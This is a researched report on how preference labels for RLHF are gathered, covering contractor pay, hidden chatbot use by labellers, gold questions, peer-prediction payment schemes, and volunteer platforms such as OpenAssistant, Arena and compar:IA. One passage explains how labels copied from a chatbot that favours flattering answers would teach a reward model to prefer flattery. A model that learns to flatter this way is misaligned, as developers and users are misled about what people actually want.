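Two days after Katya started, her project paused, and a few days later a supervisor said it had been cancelled. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. Mercor's next offer came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory meeting. The job was to judge conversations between a chatbot and its users. Because the first project had ended so quickly, she accepted, and kept working until she had to sleep.

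Other workers describe pay cuts presented as new projects. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 platform workers, and Infobae reports that nearly all described rising demands, less time per task and falling pay. One, a designer who labelled videos for Meta, earned $21 an hour until her project ended. Days later the same work reappeared under another name at $16. In November 2025, contractors accused Mercor of letting them go and then offering them another project at a much lower hourly rate, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*.

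Dzieza's interviews are good evidence that such cuts happen, but the people who agree to talk to a reporter may be unhappier than the rest. The evidence is firmer for Remotasks' departure from Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024, because its owner, Scale, admitted part of the complaint. Scale cited stronger security protocols and said it had given three weeks' notice, but later acknowledged that workers in Kenya had never received the notices, which it blamed on operational errors.

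Unstable work probably makes for worse labels. A contractor who has seen a project end after two days has little reason to fear dismissal, and one who labels late into the night because the work may be gone tomorrow will be tired. When a task ends, the people who understand it best leave, whereas Stiennon and colleagues kept their good labellers for the whole project. Katya's managers referred to the developer only as "the client", so unlike OpenAI's early labellers, she couldn't ask it what it wanted from an answer.

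### When contractors ask a chatbot

A contractor in a hurry can now paste the task into a chatbot. This raises income on a piece rate, keeps the contractor within the paid minutes on an hourly wage with a timer, and saves effort even on a plain hourly wage.

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated how many crowd workers used language models to do their tasks. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise texts, recorded their keystrokes, and trained a classifier to recognise machine-written summaries. They estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model, but cautioned that the result might not carry over to tasks that language models do less well than summarising.

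Language models have since become far more capable, and researchers still find signs of their use in crowdsourced data. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, about collecting written responses from crowd workers. It found that 44% had noticed language-model use in their data. Nearly all of that group had expected it, but half weren't sure what precautions to take. The 44% is a share of researchers rather than workers, so it can't be compared with the 2023 estimate, and it leaves out any use that nobody noticed. Neither figure measures language-model use on the vendors' own platforms, where contractors go through more screening and sometimes work under monitoring software.

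The signs researchers look for to detect chatbot use are of limited use for comparisons. Velutharambath and colleagues found that the most common signs were a distinctive writing style and unusually fast completion. A comparison is a single click, so there is no writing to examine. Fast completion is ambiguous because a contractor who skims both answers is just as fast as one who asks a chatbot.

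Buyers who score contractors by their agreement with experts may give a higher score to one who secretly passes on a model's verdicts than to one who does the work. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 165 crowd workers in the United States classify texts from published studies, with copying and pasting disabled and checks for bots. The workers agreed with expert coders less often than language models did. The task was classifying texts rather than comparing chatbot answers, so this is only indirect evidence about RLHF feedback.

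Labels that a contractor gets from a chatbot may often be right, but they record the chatbot's preferences, and the reward model is supposed to learn what people prefer. If the chatbot favours flattering answers, the reward model will too, and the developer will believe that people wanted them. If the contractor uses the developer's own chatbot, the model is in effect judging its own answers. Developers who don't know they are receiving AI feedback can't choose the judging model, write its instructions or test it for such biases, as they could if they used AI feedback openly. They also pay a human wage for labels that cost far less to generate.

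Secret chatbot use also defeats the usual remedy of asking several people. For example, if three contractors each pick the better answer 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If all three paste the two answers into the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time and gives each of them the same verdict, the vote is right only 80% of the time. The buyer has then paid three people for a single chatbot's opinion, and their perfect agreement makes the label look unusually reliable.

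## How can a buyer detect and discourage careless labelling?

A buyer of comparisons usually has no answer key, and checking every label would mean doing the work twice. Buyers therefore look for indirect evidence of care, such as test results, time logs and agreement with other contractors. A contractor who has read both answers and prefers the less popular one can still fail several of these checks.

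### Why a disagreement doesn't prove an error

If a contractor labels a photo of a cat as a dog, the label is wrong, but careful people may disagree about which of two decent answers to a question is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this preference ambiguity from label noise, and gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long.

If 70% of careful people would choose answer A and 30% would choose answer B, two careful people agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Two people who flip coins agree 50% of the time, so careful reading adds only eight percentage points. If 95% would choose A, two careful people agree 90.5% of the time.

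Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, put this into a formula. They assume that a contractor reads a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. If a careful contractor chooses A with probability p and an expert chooses it with probability q, the contractor and the expert agree with probability

½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½).

The closer p and q are to one half, the less η matters. Suppose an expert wants to determine whether a contractor always reads the pairs or always flips a coin, with at most a 5% risk of error either way. The expert needs to check more than 400 pairs if careful people split 70–30 on them, but only 13 if they split 95–5.

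Whether a sincere label can be wrong also depends on whose judgement the buyer wants. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this the "extension" model, in which contractors apply the designers' judgement on their behalf. A label that departs from the researchers' view is then an error, even if the contractor thought carefully about it. For an early dataset, Anthropic instead largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, as *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out. It's hard to call any sincere label wrong under that instruction.

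### Screening tests, time logs and written reasons

Screening tests remove people who lack the skill for the job, but they don't show how hard someone will work afterwards. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) credits this point to David Evans of the online university Udacity, where students graded each other's work. Students might do their best on the assignments that qualified them as graders and take less care with the rest.

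A test that measures agreement with the buyer also selects for the buyer's opinions. OpenAI's soft cut-off of 75% agreement could exclude a careful candidate with different views as easily as a careless one. It was also a demanding standard, since OpenAI's researchers had agreed with each other less often than that when they compared summaries.

Time logs are a cheap way to catch the most obvious rushing, since nobody can read two 400-word answers in 20 seconds. But a labeller can leave the page open without reading, and an expert may finish quickly after spotting a fatal mistake in the first line. The logs are therefore better for deciding whose work to check than whom to dismiss.

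Asking contractors to explain their choices in writing can help a buyer tell whether they read the answers. A contractor who has to write "B gives the wrong deadline for an appeal" must have found the deadline. Reasons also help a reviewer tell honest disagreement from carelessness, because a reviewer who would have chosen the other answer can still see that the contractor read both. But reasons take time to write, and a chatbot can produce plausible ones. To save time, a buyer could ask for a reason on one pair in ten, chosen at random, and only after the contractor has picked an answer.

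### How many gold questions does it take?

A gold question is an item with a known answer, mixed in with the ordinary work. The buyer counts how many each contractor gets right and sets a pass mark. Suppose one contractor is right 90% of the time and another 70%. The table gives the chance that the buyer misjudges each of them.

| Gold questions | Pass mark | 90% contractor fails | 70% contractor passes |
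|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 7.0% | 38.3% |
| 20 | 17 | 13.3% | 10.7% |
| 30 | 25 | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| 40 | 33 | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| 50 | 41 | 2.5% | 4.0% |

With ten questions, the weaker contractor passes more than a third of the time. Bringing both risks down to around 5% takes about 40 questions. Even then, a good worker who is tested repeatedly may eventually fail. A contractor who is right 90% of the time and faces 40 new gold questions every month has a 40% chance of failing at least once in a year.

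Collecting 40 results is also slow. If one item in 20 is a gold question, the contractor has to complete 800 items, which takes 80 hours at six minutes each. Katya's first project at Mercor was over within days. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb for buyers who judge workers by gold questions alone, which is to set the number of gold questions for each worker at the square root of the number of labels that worker provides. By that rule, 40 gold questions are enough for 1,600 labels.

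### Which questions to use, and how workers spot them

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) set two requirements for gold questions in preference data. The answer must be certain, because otherwise an annotator who gets it wrong may be expressing an honest preference. The question must also look like the rest of the work, or annotators will treat it differently. To find candidates, they suggest running a reward model over the pairs, keeping those where it is most confident, and having experts make the final selection. In most of the six preference datasets they tested, the reward model matched over 90% of the recorded labels on the tenth of pairs where it was most confident.

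Pairs whose correct answer is certain tend to be easy, which limits how much carelessness they can detect. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) reports that, in data from one crowdsourcing platform, good workers did much better than poor ones on harder tasks but very little better on easy ones. Someone who skims will notice that one answer helps with a crime and the other refuses, but may miss a wrong figure in the sixth paragraph. The most useful gold questions are therefore probably pairs with a definite flaw that only a careful reader would find, and experts have to write or find these by hand.

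Workers can learn to recognise gold questions when the buyer has too few of them. Suppose a contractor completes 1,000 items, and 50 of them are gold questions drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from a pool of 50. About 18 of those 50 will be questions the contractor has already seen. If ordinary items never repeat, the contractor can tell that every repeated item is gold. Two such contractors who compare their items will find about 20 gold questions in common, and they can identify these too if the buyer collects only one label for each ordinary item. They can then answer the gold questions carefully and rush everything else. The buyer can make this harder by using a larger pool, continually replacing the questions in it, and giving some ordinary items to several people.

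Liu, Cai and colleagues tested how much it matters whether gold questions are disguised. They recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and asked each to choose the safer answer in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like all the others. For the other 45, the same two questions included an instruction to select a particular answer.

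Among people given disguised gold questions, those who got both right were 92.2% accurate on the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. With visible instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Disguised questions therefore seem to separate careful people from careless ones better, but the gap was only about four points wider, which could be chance in such small groups. The experiment also doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was offered it. The other seven pairs had fairly clear answers too, so the results provide little evidence about close calls.

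### Working out who is reliable from overlaps

A buyer can avoid preparing answers in advance by giving the same comparison to several contractors and taking a majority vote. This removes many random errors, but it treats everyone as equally reliable. Suppose one contractor is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 81.6% of the time, so the buyer would do better to ask only the first contractor.

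The buyer can often work out who that is without knowing any of the answers. If contractors 1 and 2 have accuracies a₁ and a₂, and each is equally accurate whichever answer is better, their agreement rate g₁₂ satisfies

2g₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

In this example, the first contractor agrees with each of the others 59% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. The left-hand sides are 0.18, 0.18 and 0.04. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.81, so a₁ = 95%. Accuracies of 5%, 40% and 40% also satisfy the equations, so the buyer must assume that most people do better than guessing.

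The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979. It gives each worker a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix, which shows how often they give each label for each true answer. The method starts with rough guesses at the error rates and uses them to estimate the probability that each answer is correct. It then uses those probabilities to update the error rates, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Labels from workers with low error rates therefore count for more.

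The method catches people who answer at random, and it can correct for someone who leans towards one label. But it assumes that people make mistakes independently, and it can give badly wrong results when they don't. If the two 60% contractors secretly use the same chatbot and agree 100% of the time, the calculation above puts their accuracy at 100% and the careful contractor's at 59%.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each labelled by two ordinary annotators and two experts. They replaced some annotators with simulated cheats who either copied GPT-4's verdicts, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common label. They then measured how often a real annotator scored higher than a cheat. Guessing would achieve 50%. Dawid–Skene averaged 68% and simple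 agreement 65%, but in the worst tenth of the trials both fell to 41% or lower.

Zhang and colleagues' own method averaged 85%. The buyer asks a language model to judge the pairs too, and groups them by its verdict. Within each group, contractors earn points for agreeing on the same pair and lose points for agreeing on unrelated pairs. Someone who copies the model gives much the same answer throughout a group, so the gains and losses roughly cancel. The 85% comes from a favourable case in which the cheats and the buyer both used GPT-4. When the buyer used a different model from the cheats, the copied labels often kept much of their correlation with human labels. All the models tested are at least two years old, and newer ones may be harder to tell from people.

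### Expert review, and asking the same person twice

Expert review catches mistakes that a whole group of contractors would make, such as trusting a fluent but false answer. It works best when experts can look things up. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built a large preference dataset, found that people working with language models did better than people working alone, especially on objective tasks. Even its trained annotators found some pairs too ambiguous to judge with confidence.

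Reviewing enough work to assess each contractor is expensive. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert would need to check on four public datasets. On three of them, the expert would need to check between 100 and 500 labels to reduce the risk of misjudging a contractor to a reasonable level, even under optimistic assumptions. If a contractor labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert would have to check a few hundred of them every week. A company that could afford this might as well hire the experts to do the labelling, though it would still need a way to check their work.

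Their alternative is to show contractors some pairs twice and see whether they choose the same answer. Let δ be the chance that someone who reads carefully has no firm view and picks at random the second time. The two labels then match with probability

½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

If δ is 0.1, someone who always reads carefully gives matching labels 95% of the time, and someone who reads only 80% of the pairs gives them 86% of the time. The check doesn't compare labels with the majority's, so it doesn't penalize unusual but stable taste. Liu and colleagues found that it usually needed fewer items than expert review, and that its advantage was largest on ambiguous data.

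The result depends heavily on the assumption that careless people choose at random. A contractor who always picks the longer answer, or who remembers their first choices and repeats them, passes every time. Careful people also probably waver more on close pairs, whereas the model uses the same δ for all pairs. Repeats work best alongside gold questions in which the longer answer is clearly worse.

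### Paying contractors for agreement

Besides catching careless people, a buyer can make careful work pay better. Peer prediction does this without an answer key, by basing a contractor's pay on how their report compares with someone else's. The simplest version pays for every match, and the example below shows how that can go wrong.

Suppose a buyer pays contractors more the more often they agree with each other. The longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, and a contractor who reads both answers is right 85% of the time. Two such contractors agree 74.5% of the time, while someone who always picks the longer answer without reading agrees with a careful colleague 71% of the time, so reading adds almost nothing to their pay. If everyone picks the longer answer, they always agree and earn the maximum.

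Dasgupta and Ghosh correct this by subtracting the agreement that two people would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. They estimate those frequencies from other items, choosing ones that the two people did not both judge. With the labels "longer is better" and "shorter is better", the example gives:

| Contractor and colleague | Agreement | Expected by chance | Score |
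|---|---|---|---|
| Both read | 74.5% | 58.8% | 0.157 |
| One reads, one always says "longer" | 71.0% | 71.0% | 0 |
| Both always say "longer" | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Under this payment rule, workers earn money only by reading the items. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if everyone else works hard and reports honestly, each worker earns most by doing the same, and that no other stable pattern of behaviour pays more. They assume that every item has a true answer, that workers who make no effort are right half the time, and that workers don't know whose reports theirs will be compared with.

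Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, object that people can often coordinate on something easy to see, such as length or the number of grammatical mistakes when they grade student essays. In the example, if the labels are "left" and "right" and the longer answer appears equally often on each side, chance agreement is 50%. Two people who read the answers then score 0.245, while two who always choose the longer answer score 0.5. The correction worked in the table only because the labels referred to length, and a buyer can't write labels that refer to every shortcut contractors might use.

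Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme of this general kind, based only on workers' reports, can guarantee that honest effort pays best. They recommend comparing a random share of reports with a trusted evaluator's and paying a flat rate for the rest. Adding these checks to the peer-prediction schemes they examined always required at least as many checks as the flat-rate approach. When everyone else is taking the shortcut, a worker who stops loses the reward for matching, and the checks must make up for that loss as well.

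Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale needed. For chatbot answers, Gao and colleagues' assumptions look more realistic, because raters can see length and layout at a glance. But their approach compares raters' labels with a trusted judgement, and that judgement is weak evidence when experts disagree about which of two answers is better. Experiments with real people have also had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite some studies in which participants reported truthfully and another in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

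### Bonuses for passing the checks

A buyer who uses gold questions or repeated pairs can tie pay to the results in two simple ways. A threshold contract pays a bonus to anyone who passes enough checks. A linear contract pays in proportion to the share passed. *How Humans Help LLMs* measures the buyer's loss under each contract relative to an ideal case in which the buyer can see exactly how careful each contractor is. With n checks, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n under a linear contract, but only to 1/√(n log n) under a threshold contract. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore removes about 75% of the loss under a linear contract and 56% under a threshold contract.

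The threshold does worse because, with more checks, a careful contractor becomes almost certain to pass and can ease off until they are only just safe. The smaller margin brings back some risk of losing the bonus. Liu and colleagues assume that contractors dislike risk, so the buyer has to pay them extra to accept it. If contractors cared only about their average pay, a well-chosen linear contract would reach the ideal however few checks there were.

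These are mathematical results, illustrated with simulations, and they assume the buyer knows how much contractors dislike effort and risk, which real buyers don't. Liu, Cai and colleagues add that thresholds give the buyer clearer control over the minimum quality. Either contract rewards only what the checks can detect, so someone who always picks the longer answer would easily earn a bonus for consistency.

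### What happens to honest minority views

The main objection to rewarding agreement is that it teaches people to hide unusual opinions. Suppose a contractor prefers the blunter of two answers and expects 40% of colleagues to agree. At $1 per match, an honest label earns 40 cents on average, and pretending to prefer the gentler answer earns 60 cents. The buyer's data then make tastes look more uniform than they are.

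A buyer can respond by paying more for matches on rare answers. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme from 2012 that divides the reward by how common the answer is. If the base reward is $1 and 30% of all labels favour blunt answers, a match on "blunt" pays $3.33 and a match on "gentle" pays $1.43. The contractor who prefers blunt answers and expects 40% of colleagues to agree can now expect to earn $1.33 by being honest and $0.86 by pretending. This works only if people who hold a minority view think it is more common than it is among all labels. Someone who expects less than 30% agreement still does better by pretending. Contractors can also still coordinate by choosing answers according to length.

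Checking annotators against their own earlier answers avoids comparing them with a majority, but it isn't neutral either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF datasets and found that inconsistent annotators lean in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many labels never reflected a real opinion, so keeping them treats noise as human values. They may be right, but the filter could also remove people who found the questions difficult or read them differently. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) raises a similar concern about rewards for effort, which may disadvantage people with little time or little familiarity with the task.

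If the buyer only wants contractors to apply its own guidelines, the objection is much weaker, because a label that breaks the guidelines is an error. A buyer who wants to know what people prefer should penalise disagreement only on pairs where the correct choice is certain, and keep every label on the other pairs instead of only the majority's choice. If seven of ten labels favour the first answer, a reward model trained on all ten can learn that this answer is slightly better, whereas training on ten copies of the majority's choice would teach it that nobody prefers the second.

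## What do recruited volunteers give that paid workers do not?

Recruited volunteers aren't paid per comparison, so they have no financial reason to rush. At Planet Hunters, for instance, volunteers spent longer on each graph than any of the paid groups. Volunteers also bring their own questions, and few developers could afford to hire as many people. But developers have little influence over when volunteers take part, what they ask or when they leave.

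### What people get instead of pay

OpenAssistant, a 2023 project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, offered its volunteers a cause, a community, points and a place on a leaderboard. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, offers free use of many models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Chatbot Arena* that they made more than 50 models free to encourage people to take part. The site also appeals to public spirit. LMArena has told visitors that their preferences have already changed how developers train models. In a 2026 letter, *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive likens voting on the site to voting in a democracy.

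When volunteers get bored, they can leave rather than speed up as a contractor paid per task might. But careless volunteers have no job to lose, and some rewards give volunteers a reason to rush too. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a visitor who is just curious about the names can click any button. OpenAssistant gave volunteers points for completed tasks, which in effect rewarded speed as a piece rate does.

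The clearest advantage of volunteers is breadth. Chiang and colleagues' figures allow a comparison with an early Anthropic dataset made by paid crowdworkers:

| Dataset | People | Conversations | Conversations per person | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 143 | 338,704 | 2,369 | 1 |
| OpenAssistant | 13,500 | 66,497 | 4.9 | 35 |
| Chatbot Arena, to January 2024 | 90,051 | 243,329 | 2.7 | 149 |

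Arena's figure is approximate because it counts IP addresses rather than people. Even so, a crowdworker with unusual taste would have affected about 2,400 of Anthropic's conversations on average, compared with two or three for a typical Arena visitor.

### OpenAssistant's volunteers did every job

OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote the prompts, replied as the chatbot, and judged each other's messages. They completed over 625,000 tasks, according to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023). The resulting dataset has 161,443 messages, about 5% of them machine-written, and 461,292 quality ratings.

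So many volunteers wanted to write opening prompts that OpenAssistant held a lottery to decide which prompts to continue. When the researchers released the data, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations (78%) still consisted of a single prompt, and only 10,968 were complete. An employer could have told people to answer prompts instead of writing more, but OpenAssistant could only offer extra points for answers. Writing answers often required research, although many volunteers said they enjoyed that task most.

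The project checked quality mainly through other volunteers. Under the settings Köpf and colleagues published, three people reviewed each reply, and the system merged three rankings into one order. Volunteers earned much of the credit for a message later, if others ranked it highly, and they could lose points for spam. This delay made rushing less attractive than a simple payment per task would have. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which listed the people with the most reports and negative labels.

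Some contributors still cheated. The project banned people who pasted in ChatGPT's answers and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model", but Köpf and colleagues admit that some machine-written text probably remains. The project also told volunteers in its guidelines not to rank replies by length, but a progress bar under the website's writing box encouraged longer ones.

A small number of "power users" produced a large part of the dataset. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. The respondents were only about 2% of the volunteers, and they answered an invitation on the project's Discord chat server, where active members were more likely to see it. The survey may therefore describe the typical volunteer poorly but describe the people who produced most of the data fairly well.

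Most messages in the OpenAssistant dataset are in English or Spanish. Köpf and colleagues attribute the Spanish share to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning. A developer who hires contractors can control the mix of languages, but OpenAssistant's mix depended partly on who happened to promote the project.

The rankings were also less suited to RLHF because volunteers mostly ranked replies written by people, not by the model in training. After RLHF, one 30-billion-parameter model's chat rating, as judged by language models, rose from 979 to 1,068, but its score on a programming test fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Köpf and colleagues suspect that the use of human-written replies partly explains why they didn't see the consistent gains that OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT.

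### Who votes on Arena, and how well

Arena has grown far larger than OpenAssistant did. In a letter, its chief executive reported more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors. Sacra, an investment research site, dates those figures to June 2026 and says monthly visitors had doubled since January. There is only about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because people can also use the site to chat with a single model.

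In 2024, Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers. English accounted for 77% of the conversations. The prompts ranged from poetry to medical questions, and the largest of 600 topic clusters made up only 1% of them.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that didn't change during that time. The most active 1% of voters, again counted by internet address, cast 22% of the votes. The average was about three votes per address, far too few for a test with 40 gold questions, so Arena can't screen most of its voters as a buyer can screen contractors.

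To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students to re-judge 160 of Arena's battles. The students looked up facts and spent three to five minutes on each battle. They agreed with the original voters between 72.8% and 83.1% of the time, and with each other 79.4% or 89.8% of the time, depending on which models were competing.

These agreement rates are less reassuring than they look, because every battle included GPT-4-Turbo, which was then much stronger than its opponents. Against Llama-2-13B, voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time and the first student preferred it 89.4% of the time. Ignoring ties, two people choosing at random with those frequencies would agree about 75% of the time, slightly more than the actual rate of 72.8%. The battles against GPT-3.5 are better evidence that voters recognise good answers. In those battles, voters would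 agree with one student 67% of the time by chance and with the other 71%, but they actually agreed 73.8% and 83.1% of the time.

Surge AI's verdict was much harsher. Its staff reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate random votes would produce. Surge sells paid human feedback, so it has a commercial interest in making free votes look bad. Part of the difference may come from the models, since two strong answers are harder to tell apart than one from GPT-4-Turbo and one from Llama-2-13B. Surge's reviewers may also have penalised factual errors that voters missed or forgave.

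Voters' standards also change over time. Chen and colleagues found 14 pairs of unchanged models that people had judged often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The same voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. The trend persisted when the researchers controlled for topic and difficulty, but the voting records didn't include the text of the prompts, so harder questions may still explain part of the change.

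Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat through 2024. A developer who collects volunteer feedback over many months can therefore rely more on votes for one answer over the other than on votes that both are bad.

### A taste for bold text

Volunteers vote without guidelines, so their votes also reflect how an answer looks. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner on compar:IA, a French government site similar to Arena. They estimated how formatting, length and language were related to winning, after allowing for which models wrote the answers.

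An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 52.6% if the two are otherwise evenly matched. One standard deviation more length raises the chance to 52.0%, and one standard deviation more variety in vocabulary raises it to 53.9%.

These small advantages add up when one model uses far more formatting than another. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and a formatting-heavy model from the French company Mistral fell 33 places.

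The adjusted ranking may not be better, because bold text can help readers find the point and a longer answer may be more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside tests of ability and found no evidence that the adjusted one measured ability better. They recommend publishing both.

Bold text affected votes much less when people had continued the conversation before voting. They may have read more closely, but people who keep chatting may also differ from those who stop. Either way, a reward model trained on the raw votes would learn to score bold text higher. Arena now also publishes a leaderboard based on both votes and factual accuracy.

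### The dispute over "The Leaderboard Illusion"

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that a few large companies were benefiting unfairly from the volunteers' work. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that had submitted models to Arena. They found that companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

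The best of many scores is partly luck. If 27 versions are equally good and random error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a predicted win rate from 50% to 51.6%. It also said that new votes soon remove this advantage, that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that the policy had been public since March 2024. The NeurIPS conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still calls the private testing undisclosed.

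Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, complained that Arena's first replies avoided the main point, that hiding poor scores encourages companies to game the system. New votes correct a lucky score, but not the advantage of a version that a company chose because it suits Arena's voters. If those voters like bold text, testing 27 versions helps a company find the one that uses it most effectively.

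Singh and colleagues also objected to how Arena distributed its data. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, because their models appeared in so many battles. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of the battles, not 8.8%. The disagreement is largely about what counts as open. Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models whose weights are public (29.7%), and together these make 38.6%.

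Data from Arena can help a developer do well on similar questions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and that a language model judges the answers. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena data can raise a model's win rate with that judge, but it does not measure how much human voters would prefer the model.

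Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for instance to three versions at a time. LMArena's preliminary plans included neither. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

### Why some projects last

OpenAssistant lasted about ten months. Its founder, Yannic Kilcher, announced its end in October 2023, saying the team could no longer justify the work of running the infrastructure and moderation (Willison, 2023). The team still considered the project a success because others had used the dataset for training.

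The French site compar:IA is better evidence that volunteers will keep coming. It opened in October 2024, and by February 2026 it had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes from more than 300,000 visitors. Users received no money, rankings or badges, and didn't need an account (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026).

Some of compar:IA's growth will come from students who are introduced to it in a course rather than from people who sought it out. An online platform for digital skills has added the site to its AI course, and the team expects more than 1.5 million students to use it that way in 2026. Schools and universities already use the site widely, which may explain why science, technology and education make up about 32% of its prompts.

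Arena and compar:IA probably lasted because visitors immediately get two answers to their own question. OpenAssistant asked people to write answers for strangers, to help build a chatbot that did not exist yet. Money matters too. The French state pays for compar:IA, and Arena's service for businesses brings in annualised revenue of over $100 million, while OpenAssistant relied on donated computing and volunteer moderators. Volunteers might object to working unpaid for a company that earns this much, but there is no sign of this in Arena's visitor numbers so far.

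Even a lasting volunteer project may not supply what a particular developer needs for RLHF. Each vote compares two models, so compar:IA's 250,000 votes across 104 models come to about 4,800 per model, whereas Meta bought more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 alone. Even Arena can't produce votes on demand, and in July 2026 it introduced automatic scores for new models still waiting for human votes. The French government publishes compar:IA's data openly, but developers can't train on all of it, because the terms of proprietary models and some open-weight ones forbid training on their answers.

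## Do thumbs ratings skew negative?

Visitors to Arena expect to vote, but most chatbot users just want an answer and usually ignore the thumbs buttons. Developers often assume that the few who click mainly have complaints, because satisfied users are more likely to move on without rating the answer. Langfuse, which makes monitoring software for AI applications, lists "Unhappy users more likely to respond" as a drawback of explicit ratings in its documentation page *User Feedback*, but gives no data.

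The claim that thumbs ratings skew negative can mean that most ratings are negative, or that the share of negative ratings is higher than the share of bad experiences. The largest published figure contradicts the first meaning, since 86% of the ratings in a big sample from ChatGPT were thumbs-up. The second could still be true, and it matters more to a developer who wants to know how often answers fail.

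### How silence can distort the balance

Suppose a share q of answers are bad. Users who get a bad answer click thumbs-down with probability d, and users who get a good one click thumbs-up with probability s. These two probabilities are the response propensities. If users always recognise a bad answer and never press the wrong button, then

negative share of ratings = q·d / (q·d + (1 − q)·s).

Suppose 10% of 10,000 answers are bad, with d = 5% and s = 0.5%. The 1,000 bad answers get 50 thumbs-downs, and the 9,000 good ones get 45 thumbs-ups. About 53% of the ratings are then negative, even though 90% of the answers are good.

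If both groups clicked 0.5% of the time, there would be five thumbs-downs and 45 thumbs-ups, and the negative share would be exactly right. A low response rate makes the estimate noisier, but it biases the balance only if the two propensities differ. This is easier to see if we divide the negative ratings by the positive ones:

negative ratings / positive ratings = (q / (1 − q)) × (d / s).

The bias depends only on the ratio d/s, so a developer who makes the buttons more prominent and raises both propensities tenfold will collect ten times as many ratings with the same bias.

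Developers can still use biased ratings to follow a trend, as long as d/s stays the same. If the share of bad answers in the example falls from 10% to 5%, the negative share of ratings falls from 53% to 34%. But if satisfied users also rate less often and d/s doubles from 10 to 20, the negative share only falls to 51%, and the developer will hardly notice that the share of bad answers has halved.

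### What users clicked on three products

The 86% figure comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. They sampled one in 10,000 conversations from June 2024 to June 2025 and found roughly 60,000 answers that a user had rated before sending another message.

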